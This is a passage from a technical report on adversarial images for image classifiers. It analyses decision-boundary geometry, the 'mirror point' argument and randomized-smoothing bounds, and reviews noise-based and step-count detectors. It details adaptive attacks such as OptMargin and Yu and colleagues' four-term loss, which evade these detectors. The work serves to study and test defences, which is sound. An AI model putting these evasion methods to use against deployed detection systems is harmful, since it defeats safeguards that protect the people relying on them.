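If a flat boundary can lie near a natural image without making it fragile, it can do the same for an image on the other side. The argument that follows is this report's own. Let $n$ be the direction that leads straight from a natural image $x$ to the boundary, as a vector of length 1, and reflect $x$ across the boundary:

$$x' = x + 2rn$$

Reflection preserves distances, and Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. The mirror point $x'$ therefore lies at the same distance $r$ from the boundary as $x$, and noise flips its label with the same probability, $1 - \Phi(r/\sigma)$, but $x'$ has the wrong label. With $r = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $x'$ differs from the natural image by 0.6 and keeps its wrong label in 99.87% of noisy copies. Spread evenly, this difference changes each pixel value by about 0.0015. The change stays within an L∞ limit of 0.1 unless the direction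 $n$ is concentrated in a few pixels.

If the boundary is flat over the range the noise covers, and the two tests depend only on labels and distances, every correctly labelled natural image that passes the tests has a counterexample nearby. Standard attacks can easily miss it, because the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ stops before the mirror point and an attack that maximises confidence goes past it.

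Three features of real classifiers and detectors could break this symmetry: curvature, more than two classes, and a noise test that uses probabilities instead of labels.

Very slight curvature is enough to make two points at the same distance from the boundary flip at very different rates. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius $R$, with the natural image just inside it and the wrong label everywhere outside. Noise moves the image about 38.8 sideways, and over that distance the sphere curves inwards by about $38.8^2/(2R)$, which is 0.1 when $R = 7{,}500$. A natural image 0.3 from the boundary then flips in 2.3% of noisy copies, as often as if the boundary were flat and 0.2 away. Its mirror point, 0.3 outside the sphere, flips in 0.003% of copies, as if a flat boundary were 0.4 away.

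If the wrong label fills the inside of the ball instead, the two rates swap, and the mirror point is the fragile one. With $R = 2{,}500$, noise flips its label about half the time. A ball of that size is hardly curved on the scale of images, since the longest diagonal of the cube containing all images is only 388. When the boundary curves by different amounts in different directions, the average curvature determines the typical shift, because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions.

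In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the decision boundary's average curvature for two CIFAR-10 networks, at boundary points near natural images and near minimally changed adversarial images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The average had one sign for 97% of natural images on one network and 94% on the other, and the opposite sign for 96% and 93% of the adversarial images. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which sign belongs to which group, but its detection algorithm implies that the boundary bends away from natural images and around adversarial ones, which is the kind of curvature that makes mirror points fragile.

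They also built a detector based on this asymmetry. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it detected minimal adversarial changes with more than 95% accuracy, but it was less accurate when they doubled the changes. Doubling a truly minimal change leads exactly to the mirror point. These results show which way the boundary curves, but not whether it curves enough to make mirror points fail a noise test. The close match between real networks and the flat-boundary formula suggests the shift is often modest, although that comparison covers only natural images.

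With more than two classes, the symmetry may break because a third class lies close to the mirror point. If its boundary is flat and only 0.05 away, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ flips at least 31% of copies. *Robustness of classifiers* reports that boundaries between pairs of classes look nearly flat in two-dimensional slices but form sharp corners where several classes meet. The symmetry does hold in a linear classifier whose classes have equally long weight vectors, equal angles between them and equal constant terms, because reflection exchanges two classes and leaves the others unchanged. Real classes are less evenly spaced, since some dog breeds resemble each other far more than they resemble a lorry.

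A noise test on probabilities can reject an image even if noise never changes its label. Yu and colleagues' test sums the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, the mirror point passes as easily as the natural image if confidence grows at the same rate on both sides of the boundary. But suppose the gap between the two logits grows by 30 per unit of distance on the correct side and by only 10 on the wrong side. If both points are 0.3 from the boundary, noise that moves either one 0.1 closer changes the natural image's probabilities by a total of 0.005 and the mirror point's by 0.14, without changing either label. An attacker could regain confidence by moving the image deeper into the wrong class, but it would then lie farther from the boundary.

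### The least distance from the natural image

No adversarial image with the same robustness to noise can be closer to the natural image than the mirror point is, for any classifier and any shape of boundary. This follows from a theorem about randomized smoothing, a defence that replaces a classifier $f$ with a classifier $g$ that gives each image the label $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an image can move before the label from $g$ might change, and shows that a flat boundary is the worst case.

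They also cite a more general form of the result. For any label, if $s$ is the share of noisy copies that receive it, moving the image by an L2 distance $D$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ by at most $D/\sigma$.

Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies of the natural image $x$ that keep the correct label, and $q$ the share of noisy copies of the adversarial image $x'$ that keep the wrong one. At most $1-q$ of the copies of $x'$ can have the correct label. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ therefore lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the correct label's share from $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to at most $\Phi^{-1}(1-q)$, which equals $-\Phi^{-1}(q)$. This gives

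$$\|x' - x\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

The table applies this to noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ when both images are equally stable. The minimum is always twice the distance to a flat boundary, and the mirror point lies at that distance.

| Flip rate of both images | Distance of each from a flat boundary | Minimum distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.256 |
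| 1% | 0.233 | 0.465 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| One in a million | 0.475 | 0.951 |

These distances are small compared with common budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel value change by up to 0.1, for a total L2 change of up to 38.8, which is 83 times the minimum distance for a flip rate of 1%. To raise that minimum to 38.8, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 8.3, but pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

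However, the bound does rule out some adversarial images under a small L2 budget. If 99% of a natural image's noisy copies keep their label, no adversarial image within an L2 distance of 0.465 can be more than 99% stable. This holds for every classifier and doesn't depend on how hard anyone has searched.

### Thin spikes

An image that keeps its label in 99% of noisy copies must be at least 0.233 from the boundary of the smoothed classifier $g$. This guarantee does not extend to the original classifier $f$, whose boundary can be much closer.

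Suppose that $f$ labels everything around an image correctly, except inside a long cylinder that belongs to another class. The cylinder has a radius of 1, points at the image and ends 0.01 away from it. A flat boundary at that distance would change the label of 46% of noisy copies. But a noisy copy lands in the cylinder only if the noise moves it sideways by less than 1, and in this many dimensions the sideways movement is almost always close to 38.8. Even if the cylinder had a radius of 30, fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{3600}$ would land in it.

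*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry to analyse noise as a defence. They compare regions of the wrong label that have the same volume but different shapes. Noise works best when the region is a thin filament, because the noise pushes an adversarial image back out, and worst when the region is a ball around the image. They also point out that limited curvature prevents a filament from being arbitrarily thin.

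An adversarial image inside a thin filament of the wrong label would therefore fail the noise test. To pass the test and still lie close to a boundary, an image must be in a region of the wrong label large enough to hold nearly all of its noisy copies. The nearby boundary can be a side of that region, as for the mirror point, or the edge of a spike of another label that reaches into it. So an attack can move an image deep into the wrong region without moving it away from every boundary. The spike helps the attacker only if the proximity test's gradient steps reach it, because the test counts those steps instead of measuring distance directly.

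An ImageNet example in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* shows that using noise to estimate the distance to one class can miss a closer boundary with another. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would put it 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found an image labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of noisy copies on the wrong side. Without knowing the share of copies labelled "indri", one can't tell whether the attack found a flat boundary or a spike.

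### What a limited number of noise samples establishes

A real noise test estimates the flip rate from a limited number of noisy copies. If the true rate is $\mu$, the probability that $n$ copies all keep their label is $(1-\mu)^n$. This is below 5% once $\mu$ exceeds $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. So a tester who sees no flips in $n$ copies can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about $3/n$.

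The limit is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a flat boundary would then be at least 0.19 and 0.27 away, respectively. This distance grows slowly as the tester adds samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a distance of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, even when $f$ gives the same label everywhere. Certifying one ImageNet image with that many samples took them 110 seconds, whereas a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

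Testing only a few noisy copies of each image will miss many real weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ had an error rate of at least one in a thousand on about 40% of test images. At exactly that rate, 100 noisy copies of an image contain no error about 90% of the time.

Yu and colleagues define their noise test with a single noise vector. An image with a flip rate of 10% keeps its label in nine out of ten such tests, although the test may still detect it from the change in probabilities. Using more noise vectors would detect most such images, but no feasible number would find a spike that random noise hits less than once in $10^{3600}$ tries.

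## Measurements of noise and boundary distance around adversarial images

Since 2015, researchers have tested the region around adversarial images with random noise, random directions and second attacks. Some found these images far more fragile than natural ones, while others found them more stable. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups made their adversarial images and which networks they used.

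### Noise around minimal changes

Early sceptics suspected that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search could reach. Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested this with noise in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They used three classifiers, which were a linear classifier and a small convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images by using an optimiser to find the smallest change that gave an image a chosen wrong label. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original, drawing 100 noisy copies at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

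The adversarial images were not isolated points, since moving all their noisy copies out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial change, especially on ImageNet. The original images were much more stable under noise than the adversarial ones.

The geometry of a flat boundary explains much of this. If noise has the same size per pixel as the adversarial change, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length is perpendicular to the boundary, where $d$ is the number of input values. For OverFeat, which takes 146,523 values, that share is 1/383. An adversarial change that overshoots a flat boundary by 1% of its own length therefore puts the image 3.8 standard deviations of the noise past the boundary, and fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 flips back. With MNIST's 784 values, the same overshoot is only 0.28 standard deviations, and 39% flip back. But with a single flat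 boundary, no more than half of the copies flip back, however strong the noise. Where more than half do, either the boundary curves around the images or several boundaries lie close by.

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, based a defence on the fragility of minimal adversarial changes. They used the CW attack to make adversarial versions of one handwritten 0 with each of the nine wrong labels, then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each version. For most of these adversarial images, the network labelled a majority of the points 0. Region classification therefore replaces the network's label for an image with the most common label among 1,000 random points from such a cube around it. The method resembles randomized smoothing, but uses uniform noise and provides no robustness guarantee.

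Cao and Gong used the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on a validation set of natural images. Within it, each pixel value can change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as for the ordinary networks.

The defence worked better against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, the L2 version of CW produced the attacker's chosen label for every image on the ordinary network, but for only 2.6% under region classification. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random starting point, still succeeded 29% of the time under region classification. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 72% on the ordinary network. CW was the best of these attacks at keeping changes small, but its images survived noise least often. Cao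 and Gong suggest that larger changes tend to carry an image farther past the boundary.

They also tried scaling up the change CW found. Doubling a minimal change reaches the mirror point when the boundary is flat, so this experiment partly tests the argument in the previous section. On MNIST, doubling worked best and succeeded 64% of the time. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the change from the L∞ version of CW by 2.8 worked best and succeeded 85% of the time. Larger factors did worse because they pushed images into a third class.

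With a success rate of 64%, many mirror points keep the wrong label in most noisy copies, but the symmetry often fails. Curvature, third classes and the limits on pixel values could all be responsible. Many MNIST pixels are already fully black or white and cannot move past those limits. Some of the doubled digits also no longer looked like the original digit to a person.

High-confidence CW did better, reaching a 100% success rate under region classification, but it needed about 70% more distortion than minimal CW on MNIST and about 100% more on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong still counted the added distortion as a gain for the defender, and named noise-robust adversarial images as a topic for future work.

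### OptMargin

He and colleagues designed an attack, OptMargin, to beat region classification without so much distortion. It fools 20 shifted copies of the classifier at once. If $y$ is the correct label, the attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(0,\; Z(x'+v_i)_y-\max_{j\neq y}Z(x'+v_i)_j\Big)$$

Each term in the sum is the CW margin loss with $\kappa = 0$, computed after adding a shift $v_i$ to the image. Nineteen of the shifts are random orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the twentieth is zero, so that the image itself also gets a wrong label. OptMargin draws its shifts once and reuses them at every step, whereas expectation over transformation draws new noise each time.

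If the boundary is flat, 19 directions are enough even for an image with 3,072 values, because only the part of each shift that points at the boundary matters. The largest of 19 such parts is typically about 1.84 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used shifts with a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A flat boundary would require an extra L2 distance of about 15 on that scale, which adds 0.27 to the RMS distortion. The actual increase was 0.31 on an ordinary network and 0.25 on an adversarially trained one. On MNIST and ImageNet, the increase was about four times the flat-boundary prediction, which suggests that the boundary there curves around adversarial images.

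The table shows results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The third column converts distortions to L2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. These distances are rough estimates because they rest on the assumptions that minimal CW stops at the nearest boundary and that the other attacks continue in the same direction.

| CIFAR-10 images | Average distortion (RMS, 0–255) | Estimated distance to the boundary (L2, 0–1) | Correct labels under region classification |
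|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 0.18 | 93% |
| CW, κ = 0 | 0.824 | about 0 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 1.13 | 0.07 | 5% |
| CW, κ = 40 | 2.86 | 0.44 | not tested |

OptMargin defeated region classification with a change only 37% larger than the minimum. Warren He and colleagues tested 100 images and drew 100 points around each. On MNIST, OptMargin reduced region classification's accuracy to 1%. On a small ImageNet sample, it reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with 66% for natural images.

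If the estimates are roughly right, the OptMargin images were closer to the boundary than natural images were, but still stable under small noise. An image 0.07 from a flat boundary would almost never change its label under noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, the level that Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated. This doesn't make the OptMargin images counterexamples, because He and colleagues ran neither of Yu and colleagues' two tests. But an image evidently doesn't have to be deep inside the wrong region to keep its wrong label under small noise.

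### Boundaries in random directions

He and colleagues then looked farther out. From each CIFAR-10 image, they moved along 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. For MNIST, they used 784 directions and moved both ways along each.

OptMargin images were farther from decision boundaries than minimal CW images, but closer than natural images. This agrees with the rough distances above, since 0.07 is less than 0.18. Adversarial images also tended to have a single neighbouring class in most directions, though this tendency was weaker for OptMargin images. On MNIST, no simple threshold on the minimum or median distance separated OptMargin images from natural images.

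A small neural network could separate adversarial images from natural ones using the sorted boundary distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. For OptMargin images on the ordinary MNIST network, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural images and missed 7.2% of adversarial ones. He et al. base accuracy on the worse of the two error rates, which gives 90.4%. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 96.4%, on the adversarially trained network, though they tested on only 100 examples.

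The detector's accuracy depended heavily on which attack produced its training images. When He and colleagues trained it on minimal CW images instead, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin images on the ordinary MNIST network and 56.8% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. They did not attack the detector itself. High accuracy against OptMargin therefore means that this attack's images have recognisable surroundings, which is unsurprising because the attack stops as soon as its 20 copies are fooled.

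These distances also differ from the distance to the nearest boundary. If the boundary is flat, it is typically about 55 times farther away along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions than along the shortest path. Even a search of 1,000 random directions can miss a nearby boundary that a single gradient step would find. The distances that He and colleagues measured therefore reflect noise tolerance in many directions more than proximity to the boundary.

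### High confidence after adversarial training

High-confidence adversarial images are easy to make on an ordinary network but need far larger changes on an adversarially trained one. On the CIFAR-10 network that He and colleagues trained adversarially, CW with $\kappa = 40$ succeeded for 73% of images. Those images had an average RMS distortion of 37.4, 13 times as much as on the ordinary network. The training covered changes of at most 8 to any pixel value. An RMS change can't exceed the largest single change, so an image with the average distortion is far outside that limit.

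Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, ran CW against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a fixed distortion budget. They counted only images within an L2 distance of 1.6, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On the same scale, the distortion of 37.4 is about 8.1. The success rate was 72% at $\kappa = 0$, 21% at $\kappa = 10$ and zero from $\kappa = 15$ on.

Robustness to small noise required much less distortion than high confidence. On He and colleagues' adversarially trained network, OptMargin succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 4.08, compared with 3.83 for minimal CW. Region classification labeled only 5% of the OptMargin images correctly. If adversarial training makes the classifier's scores change more slowly, an image must move much farther to gain a lead of 40 logits, whereas its label can survive small noise at only a modest distance from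 the boundary.

Adversarial training had no consistent effect on how much noise natural images tolerate. Along the random directions that He and colleagues tested, it moved decision boundaries farther from natural CIFAR-10 images but closer to natural MNIST images. A detector's threshold for "as stable as a natural image" therefore has to be set using the network that the detector protects.

### Persistence

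*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures how much noise an image tolerates. An image's $\gamma$-persistence is the largest noise level $\sigma$ such that, at every lower level, at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its noisy copies keep its label. The paper uses $\gamma = 0.7$ and finds the persistence by repeatedly halving an interval of noise levels. For an image at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, 0.7-persistence is about $1.9r$. When the boundary is curved, two images at the same distance from it can have very different persistence.

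Bell and colleagues trained MNIST networks of different sizes and attacked each with the same kind of optimiser, which balances keeping the change to the image small against producing the wrong label. For each network, they averaged results across 300 natural and 300 adversarial images. Their ImageNet results use goldfinch photographs and several attacks with randomly chosen target labels.

| Network | Persistence of natural images | Persistence of adversarial images |
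|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single layer, weak regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, single layer, strong regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the convolutional MNIST network, natural images tolerated more than eight times as much noise as adversarial ones, but on the single-layer networks adversarial images tolerated more. (Regularisation here means a penalty on large weights during training.) Bell and colleagues explain that these simple networks are so hard to fool that the attack must change the image a great deal, often making it more stable than a natural image. This is plausible for the first row, but a persistence of 12.22 is many times the usual pixel range of 0 to 1. Noise that large obscures the image,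 so the figure may mostly reflect which label the network gives to pure noise.

The type of attack was the same for all the MNIST networks, so the reversal must come largely from the networks. The reversal also means that a rule such as "adversarial images are less stable than natural ones" can be right for one classifier and wrong for another that does the same task.

Bell and colleagues also followed a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply as the line crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, points equally far from it on either side would have the same persistence. The drop suggests that the boundary curves in favour of the natural image's class, which makes points on the adversarial side less robust to noise than points equally far away on the natural side. They plot one such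 path as an example, so it is unclear how large the asymmetry usually is.

### Detectors that look for opposite signs

Zhao and colleagues assume that training pushes the boundary away from natural images, while attackers stop just after crossing it. Their detector attacks each input and counts the steps until the label changes. It rejects inputs that need too few steps, whereas Yu and colleagues' proximity test rejects inputs that need too many.

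To check the assumption, Zhao and colleagues estimated distances to the boundary with CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image. They used 100 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.385 for natural images, 0.274 for FGSM images, 0.033 for BIM images and 0.0005 for minimal CW images. The detector worked better on the types of adversarial image with lower average scores. When it used BIM for its second attack, it ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one 99.8% of the time for CW images, 86.4% for BIM images and 71.2% for FGSM images. Guessing would give 50%.

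High confidence weakens the signal. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps from 1 to 43 and the L2 distortion from 1.71 to 2.53. Zhao and colleagues raised $\kappa$ as their adaptive attack, and about 3% of MNIST images got past the detector at $\kappa = 20$, the highest value they tried. In the example they show, a high-confidence change was about twice the size of the minimal one, so the attack could probably have made larger changes within their L2 limit of 8.4. A second detector they added, which looks for large distortions, caught every adversarial image at $\kappa = 20$.

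They dismissed a more direct attack, which would add the step count to the attacker's loss, because the count has no gradient. This reason is weak, because an attacker can instead optimise a smooth quantity that rises with the count, as confidence does in their own results.

In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) use a second attack to recover an adversarial image's correct label. They assume a separate detector has already identified the input as adversarial, then attack the input until its label changes and return the new label. In tests without a chosen target label, the new label was correct for 91% to 100% of images across three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and seven original attacks. Some of the lowest rates were for LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients and tends to produce images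 farther from the boundary.

Such results are not evidence that adversarial images are close to a boundary. Morimoto and colleagues let the second attack run until the label changes, so a high success rate shows only that the natural image's class is usually the first one the attack reaches, however far away the boundary is. A mirror point would also pass this test, because the shortest path back across the boundary leads to the correct class.

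CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions, gave the opposite result under noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, ran PGD to maximise CLIP's classification loss and then added uniform random noise to natural and adversarial images. They measured how far the noise moved the image's embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents it:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

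The embeddings from CLIP's image encoder moved unusually little for adversarial images when the noise was at most 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, but disproportionately far when it was stronger. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability", and note that the result for small noise contradicts an earlier finding that such noise affects adversarial images more than natural ones.

Their defence treats a $\tau$ below 0.2 as a warning sign. It then changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 to push the image's embedding away from where it started. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on this counterattack.

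The CLIP result does not directly contradict the persistence figures. Xing and colleagues did not define stability by label changes, and an embedding can move without changing the label. Persistence also depends on the noise level at which 30% of copies change their label, while the CLIP images were unusually stable only under weak noise. An adversarial image can be stable under weak noise and still change its label at a lower noise level than a natural image does.

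*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, describes a detector for medical images that also relies on adversarial images being fragile under noise. It adds Gaussian noise to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, and rejects an image if the network's output changes too much. The threshold is two standard deviations of the changes seen in natural images. Across three networks and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images on average, with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

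They stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, which favours images just past the boundary. They also left out attacks that failed. Most importantly, they did not run an adaptive attack. They argue that the detector is resistant because an attack that survives noise is hard to create, and they even mention "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". In 2017, expectation over transformation had produced wrong labels that survive noise, and OptMargin did the same in 2018. Both results rule out the general argument for the detector's resistance, though neither shows that this detector would fail.

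The four detectors below use only two kinds of measurement, yet they disagree about which results are suspicious.

| Detector | Measurement | Result it treats as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Steps to change the label | Too few |
| Yu and colleagues, proximity test | Steps to change the label | Too many |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Change in output under noise | Too large |
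| Xing and colleagues | Change in embedding under noise | Too small |

Each choice suits the adversarial images its designers had in mind. The radiology and CLIP studies both used PGD, but one stopped at the first wrong label and the other kept maximising the loss. An attack that stops early tends to leave a fragile image near the boundary, while one that continues tends to leave a more stable image farther away. Bell and colleagues' results for single-layer networks show that the classifier can reverse this pattern even with the same type of attack. Adversarial images therefore don't respond to noise or a second attack in one consistent way, so a detector trained to recognise one response has to be tested against attackers who aim to produce a different one.

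## The detector built on both properties

Yu and colleagues (cited elsewhere as Hu et al., NeurIPS 2019) designed their detector to reject both fragile adversarial images near the boundary and noise-robust ones far from it. They then wrote an adaptive attack against it. The detector did far better than earlier detectors they tested the same way, but about half of the ImageNet images from their strongest attack passed every test.

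### Three measurements and three thresholds

The noise test (C1) compares the classifier's probabilities for an image $x$ with those for a noisy copy:

$$\Delta = \|h(x) - h(x+v)\|_1, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$\Delta$ adds up the absolute changes in probability across all classes, so it is 0 if the noise changes nothing and 2 if all the probability moves to other classes. Yu and colleagues chose noise levels that barely affect predictions for natural images, which gave $\sigma = 0.1$ on ImageNet and $\sigma = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10.

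The proximity test (C2) runs PGD on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. The targeted version (C2t) counts the steps $K_t$ needed to reach one chosen class, and the untargeted version (C2u) counts the steps $K_u$ needed to reach any other class. On ImageNet, C2t takes at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.005, while C2u takes at most 1,000 with a step size of 0.2. Both can change each pixel value by up to 0.03, which is enough to switch the label of most natural images.

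The detector rejects an image if $\Delta$, $K_t$ or $K_u$ exceeds its threshold. Yu and colleagues report results for thresholds at which the detector wrongly rejects 10% or 20% of natural images.

### An attack on the noise test alone

Their central observation comes from an attack designed to beat only the noise test. It minimises the sum of two terms. The first pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label $t$, and the second is the average of $\Delta$ over random noise.

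The first term pushes the classifier's output toward the natural image's probabilities with those of the correct class and the target swapped, rather than toward full confidence in the wrong label. If the classifier gives a photograph 80% for "turtle" and 1% for "rifle", the attacker aims for 1% "turtle" and 80% "rifle". The classifier is then about as confident on the adversarial image as on the natural one.

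Yu and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-101, using up to 400 steps of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each pixel's gradient by its recent size. At first, noise changed the probabilities of adversarial images much more than those of natural images. After about 100 steps the two ranges of $\Delta$ began to overlap, and the adversarial images later became less sensitive to noise than natural ones. At almost the same point, $K_t$, the number of steps to a random target class, began to rise above its level for natural images. By step 400, the middle ranges of $K_t$ for natural and adversarial images hardly overlapped.

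These ranges run from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so they leave out 60% of the images. Suppose the bottom of the adversarial range just touches the top of the natural range. A threshold at that point would accept 30% of adversarial images and reject 30% of natural ones. The curves therefore show that the two groups differ, but not that every noise-robust image is far from the boundary.

Neither term in the attack rewards staying near the boundary, either. The attack kept reducing $\Delta$ after the adversarial images had become as stable as natural ones, although the noise test doesn't require more stability than that. Some of the increase in $K_t$ may have come from this extra stability.

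### The four-term loss

Yu and colleagues' full attack adds two terms for the proximity test. It minimises

$$L^* = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

where $L_1$ is the term for the wrong label and the others are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_2 &= \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\|h(x') - h(x'+v)\|_1 \\
L_3 &= \mathbb{E}_{y \neq t}\;\ell\big(h(x' - \alpha\,\delta_y),\, y\big) \\
L_4 &= -\,\ell\big(h(x' + \alpha\,\delta_t),\, t\big)
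\end{aligned}$$

Here $\ell(h(x), y)$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log h(x)_y$, which is large when class $y$ has a low probability. The vector $\delta_y$ is the gradient of that loss at $x'$, and $\alpha$ is a step size.

$L_2$ is for the noise test. $L_3$ is for the targeted proximity test. It simulates one gradient step towards a random other class $y$ and rewards the attacker if the result is close to that class or already in it. $L_4$ is for the untargeted test. It simulates one step away from the label $t$ and rewards the attacker if $t$ is no longer the top-scoring class. The attacker uses simulated steps because the detector's actual step count is a whole number and has no useful gradient.

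The weight $\lambda$ is 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, so that nearly every image gets a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues call the combined loss "exceptionally complicated". They suspected that $L_1$ would dominate and that the other three terms, which have no weights of their own, would hardly affect the result.

The terms also differ in scale and in how closely they match the tests. $L_2$ can't exceed 2, but $L_3$ is about 14 for a class with a probability of one in a million. $L_4$ has no lower limit, so the attacker can keep reducing it long after the image would pass the untargeted test. Minimizing $L_3$ means looking for an image that can reach any other class in a single step, although the detector allows several steps to one class. An attacker only needs to get three measurements below their thresholds, but minimizing this loss also puts effort into lowering them further.

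### What the detection rates imply

Yu and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.1, large enough to visibly distort many of them. They tested two versions of $L_1$, one based on the cross-entropy loss and the other on the margin loss from CW, and three learning rates, which control the optimiser's step size. The table shows the share of adversarial images that the detector caught.

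| Loss and learning rate | Noise test alone, 20% false positives | C2t alone, 20% false positives | All tests, 20% false positives | All tests, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% | 26.9% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% | 26.4% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% | 37.8% |
| Margin, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 51.2% |
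| Margin, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 48.2% |
| Margin, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% | 60.1% |

The second and third columns show the trade-off. At the lowest learning rate, the noise test does better than the targeted proximity test. At higher rates, the attack easily evades the noise test, but more of its images fail the proximity test. In at least one setting, each test alone does about as well as, or worse than, rejecting 20% of all images at random, which would catch 20% of adversarial ones.

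The combined detector sometimes catches fewer images than the noise test does alone, because its three tests share one false-positive allowance and each therefore needs a looser threshold than it would by itself.

The worst detection rates are 49.0% at the stricter thresholds and 26.4% at the looser ones, so 51.0% and 73.6% of the adversarial images passed every test. Nearly all the images had a wrong label, so most of those that passed were counterexamples, about 500 of 1,000 in the first case and more than 700 in the second. The detector's own evaluation had therefore already refuted the claim that no such images exist.

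However, an image can pass without being typical. At a false positive rate of 20%, at least four in five natural images fall below each threshold, and an adversarial image can pass with a measurement near the top of that range. Even in the attacker's best setting, adversarial images failed about two and a half times as often as natural ones. The data therefore support a trade-off on average, but they contradict Yu and colleagues' description of the criteria as "mutually exclusive".

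To support that description, Yu and colleagues plotted the average of each loss term over the 1,000 images. After 50 steps, $L_2$ had returned to its low starting level, while $L_3$ remained too high. But the average of $L_3$ can stay high even if many images reach a low value, and the detection rates imply that many did pass the test $L_3$ stands for.

The attack also may not have converged. Yu and colleagues describe 50 steps as enough to guarantee convergence, but they attribute the noise test's success at the lowest learning rate to "under-optimization" of $\Delta$. If all the runs had converged to equally good solutions, the learning rate should have mattered much less.

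### Other networks, budgets and datasets

On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the worst detection rates were 46.8% at a 20% false positive rate and 19.9% at 10%. In the latter case, about 80% of the adversarial images passed all three tests: C1, C2t and the untargeted one. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these results that the adversary "cannot simultaneously fool both criteria C1 and C2t".

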